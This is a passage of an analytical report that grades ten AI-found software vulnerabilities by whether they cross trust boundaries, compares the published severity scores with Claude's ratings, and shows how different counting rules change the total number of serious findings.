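| Gitea, source code storage, CVE-2026-58435 | Holds a write-access key for one project | One project and the owner's others | Such keys cover a single project | Reads large files from other private projects | 5.4 Medium, scorer not named | Only under stated conditions: the server uses Git LFS |
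| Temporal, business processes, CVE-2026-5199 | Can write in their own namespace | One customer's namespace and another's | Implied by the separate namespaces | Signals, resets or deletes others' processes | 2.3 Low, Temporal's record | Only under stated conditions: internal components have rights across namespaces |
| util-linux, basic system tools, CVE-2026-13595 | Can present a crafted storage device | Device's contents and a root process | Not stated in the advisory | Limited disclosure or denial of service | 6.8 Medium, Red Hat's record | Cannot be told: the practical effect is unclear |
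| OpenSC, smart-card software, CVE-2026-40528 | Can supply a card profile | Profile's author and the setup tool's user | Only administrators should be able to change profiles | Corrupts the setup tool's memory | 3.8 Low, VulnCheck; 6.7 Medium, Red Hat; 7.8 High, NIST | Crosses none: administrators already control the computer |
| FreeRDP, remote desktop, CVE-2026-64624 | Can get someone to open a connection file | File's author and the user's computer | The feature was undocumented | Runs commands on the user's computer | 8.5 High, VulnCheck; "unimportant", Debian | Crosses by default: opening such a file is ordinary use |

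The CVE record for the Linux flaw describes a memory error and its repair but not who could exploit it or what they would gain, so a grader who had only the record would have had to write "cannot be told". In August 2026, a comment in Red Hat's *Bug 2467019 (CVE-2026-43074)* reported that someone had published a working exploit that gives a low-privileged local process root access. Anthropic's list also describes the flaw as raising an unprivileged user's rights. Gaining rights this way breaks a central promise in the Linux kernel's threat model.

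The evidence for the conditional verdicts is strongest for Temporal, because Docker's *CVE-2026-5199* records that the flaw also affected Temporal Cloud, the company's hosted service, when the attacker and victim were on the same part of it. The attacker also had to know or guess the identifiers of the victim's processes, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026).

The Gitea vulnerability requires the server to use Git LFS, an extension for storing large files. Project owners commonly give automated build systems a key that is supposed to open only one project. GitLab warns that if the project's owner is also the site's administrator, anyone holding that key could reach every file stored through Git LFS on the server.

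The grade for Rocket.Chat is less certain. An OAuth app lets another program connect using Rocket.Chat accounts, so many operators have a reason to configure one, but the record doesn't show how many do. The attacker's level of access is also unclear. OSV's *CVE-2026-29198* (2026) describes taking over "the first user with a generated token", while Anthropic's list describes administrator permissions. That user may often be an administrator, but the record doesn't establish this.

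### Firecracker and customers who are root

Firecracker lets one computer run many small virtual machines. CVE-2026-5747 requires root privileges, but only inside one of those virtual machines. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes Firecracker as software for services that several customers share. Like a firm's administrator in the bookkeeping example, a customer has no rights beyond their own machine, so the root requirement doesn't make this one of the administrator-only bugs that give an attacker nothing new.

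AWS gives two possible effects, and they deserve different grades. The attacker might crash the Firecracker process. Each process runs a single virtual machine, so this would stop a machine the attacker could already shut down. The attacker might instead run code on the host, which would cross the boundary that Firecracker exists to protect.

Running code has further preconditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular settings for snapshots (saved copies of a virtual machine's state). Both effects also require the operator to have switched on an optional way of connecting virtual devices. It is plausible that an operator would have done so, because AWS warns that switching back may slow the machine. But AWS also says none of its own services were affected, so the bulletin gives no example of an exposed service.

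An attacker who runs code on the host might still face another barrier. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), an advisory about a different flaw, describes a companion program called the jailer, which confines an attacker who escapes a virtual machine. A grader should therefore not read "code on the host" as "full control of the host".

The verdict is conditional because a customer could cross the boundary only if the optional feature was on and the further preconditions were met. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) gives two scores, 8.7 and 7.5, which are both High and don't show how many operators use the feature. If further analysis showed that the attacker could only crash their own machine and not execute code, the verdict would change to "crosses none".

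### The util-linux flaw and a policy that doesn't apply

The kernel developers' exclusion for malicious disk images doesn't apply to CVE-2026-13595. The flaw also involves a crafted storage device, but it is in util-linux, a collection of system tools separate from the kernel.

The exclusion exists because an administrator chooses which disks to attach, but that reason doesn't apply either. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-13595*, the system automatically runs the faulty code as root when someone connects a device. A stranger's data therefore reaches a powerful program, as in the hiking club's gallery.

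The attacker's gain is harder to determine, because the description mentions "limited information disclosure or denial of service" without specifying which information or service. A failure that only stops the computer from recognising the attacker's own drive gives the attacker nothing new, but one that stops other people from using their devices crosses a boundary. Leaked memory helps the attacker only if they can read it.

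The ratings don't resolve this. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZRDQDR79*, Claude rated the finding critical, the security firm rated it high and the maintainer rated it medium. The published score of 6.8 is based on an assumed High loss of availability, but a reader can't tell what stops working.

Anthropic found the memory error with a testing program that passes data to the library, so the test confirms the error but doesn't show its effect on a normal desktop. The finding should stay at "cannot be told" until someone checks that effect on a standard installation.

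### OpenSC's administrator-only file

The missing fact in the OpenSC case was who can supply the profile, a file of instructions for setting up a smart card. OpenSC's *Security Considerations* (2012), part of the developers' documentation, tells users to make sure that only administrators can change profile files. It warns that someone who alters a profile could leave a card's private keys readable by everyone, and that OpenSC can't protect a card from anyone who can change these files.

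An administrator who can change the profile can already run programs on the computer. Corrupting the setup tool's memory gives them no new power, so the flaw crosses no trust boundary when operators follow the documented rule.

The documentation predates the finding by more than 13 years, so the developers can't have written it to dismiss Claude's report. The verdict would change if a common setup guide included instructions to download profiles from strangers, because a profile's author could then attack someone else's computer.

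The published scores range from 3.8 to 7.8, mainly because the scorers disagree about damage. NIST assumes that an attacker could do High damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, while VulnCheck assumes Low damage to all three. Changing only those three ratings to Low reduces NIST's score to 5.3. The rest of the gap comes from VulnCheck's assumptions that the attacker needs physical access and that the attack works less reliably.

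According to OpenSC's documentation, only administrators may change profiles, which would make the required privileges High. NIST and VulnCheck rated them None, and Red Hat rated them Low. Under the documentation's assumption, the correct base score would be 0.0, because the administrator gains nothing.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40528* (2026) shows that VulnCheck's record also has a version 4.0 score of 1.0. Someone could therefore cite a published score to describe the same bug as either almost harmless or High.

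### Whether to trust a FreeRDP connection file

FreeRDP connects a user to another computer's desktop. People can save connection settings in a file and send it to others. Before version 3.28.0, such a file could also make FreeRDP run commands on the user's own computer, skip checking the server's identity, or share local files.

Debian correctly notes that this matters only when someone handles an untrusted file, but that condition is easily met. Connection files are useful partly because one person can prepare them for another. Opening one implies some trust, since the file specifies which computer to contact, but it doesn't imply permission to run commands on the user's own machine.

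The developers' change note supports this reading. Novak (2026), in *[client,common] deactivate cli parsing in RDP files*, calls the feature undocumented and warns of unintended side effects. Users could hardly have accepted a risk that wasn't documented, so the flaw crosses a boundary by default, as the Cursor flaw did when a developer opened an unfamiliar folder.

The claim in the public description that the attack works "without user interaction" is overstated, because someone still has to open the file. The ratings in NixOS's *FreeRDP RDP File Parser Remote Code Execution via CLI Options* include this user action and produce the published 8.5.

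Debian also lists FreeRDP 3.30.0 as vulnerable, even though the developers had disabled the feature two versions earlier. This is probably because anyone building the program can still switch the feature back on. A count of the packages that Debian marks as vulnerable would therefore include some where the attack no longer works by default.

### How the total changes with the counting rule

All ten findings have CVE records, but other reasonable rules produce much smaller totals.

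| Rule | Total | Findings counted |
|---|---|---|
| Has a CVE record | 10 | All |
| Crosses a boundary by default or under stated conditions | 8 | All except util-linux and OpenSC |
| Attacker needs no account | 6 | Ghost, Rocket.Chat, runc, util-linux, OpenSC, FreeRDP |
| Score is High or Critical | 5 | Ghost, Rocket.Chat, Firecracker, Linux, FreeRDP |
| Crosses a boundary by default | 3 | Ghost, Linux, FreeRDP |
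| Works over the network with no account and no user action | 2 | Ghost, Rocket.Chat |
| Meets both of the last two rules | 1 | Ghost |

A company could truthfully announce ten vulnerabilities, five serious vulnerabilities or three that cross a boundary by default. A smaller total can leave out a serious flaw and keep a lesser one. For example, counting only flaws that need no account excludes the Linux flaw, which gives an ordinary user full control of a machine, but includes the OpenSC flaw, which gives an attacker nothing if operators follow the instructions.

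Requiring a High or Critical score matches the boundary verdicts more closely here, since all three flaws that cross a boundary by default meet that requirement. But Rocket.Chat and Firecracker also meet it, because their conditions don't lower their base scores. Using NIST's score for OpenSC instead of VulnCheck's raises the total from five to six by adding OpenSC, which crosses no boundary.

Using Claude's ratings would change the total much more. Claude rated the util-linux and Temporal flaws critical, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VN61PHA0* and *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6* show that it rated the Gitea and runc flaws high. All four have published scores of Medium or Low. Anthropic also lists the five flaws with published scores of High or Critical as high or critical. If Claude gave those five similar ratings, the total would be nine instead of five.

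The runc case shows how such a difference can arise even when everyone agrees that a boundary exists. According to *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026), a malicious image could change files on the host, but only by deleting files with one particular name or adding links with fixed names and targets. The most plausible harm the maintainers identified was a service rejecting its configuration.

They scored the flaw 3.3 and published the fix without an embargo. Treating the container and host as separate security authorities would raise the score only to 3.6. Their low score is more persuasive than the high ratings from Claude and the hired firm because it comes with an exact account of what the attacker can change.

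Claude was the first to report at most nine of the ten flaws. Sarai credits someone called Davias with finding the runc flaw first. Three other people reported it later, including Arthur Chan of Ada Logics, the firm that reported Claude's finding to the maintainers. Claude may still have found the flaw independently, which would be evidence of its ability, but the maintainers would have learned of the problem without Claude.

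Totals can also count the same finding more than once. On Anthropic's list, four findings each appear under two CVE identifiers. Three FreeRDP advisories list the same three findings, so adding up their entries gives nine findings instead of three. Most of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by 2 November, however, had no CVE record, since its whole ledger contained only 230.

These ten published and repaired flaws were chosen for variety, so their proportions can't be generalized to all AI-found flaws. In particular, they don't show that 30% of Claude's findings cross a boundary by default.

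Another grader could also reach different verdicts on four of the findings. Gitea would move to "crosses by default" if the grader treated Git LFS as ordinary use. The runc flaw would move there too if the grader considered only Podman and containerd users, and so would the util-linux flaw if a test showed that it disrupted other people's devices. FreeRDP might become conditional if the grader expected users to check every connection file. Depending on these four verdicts, two to six findings could cross a boundary by default.
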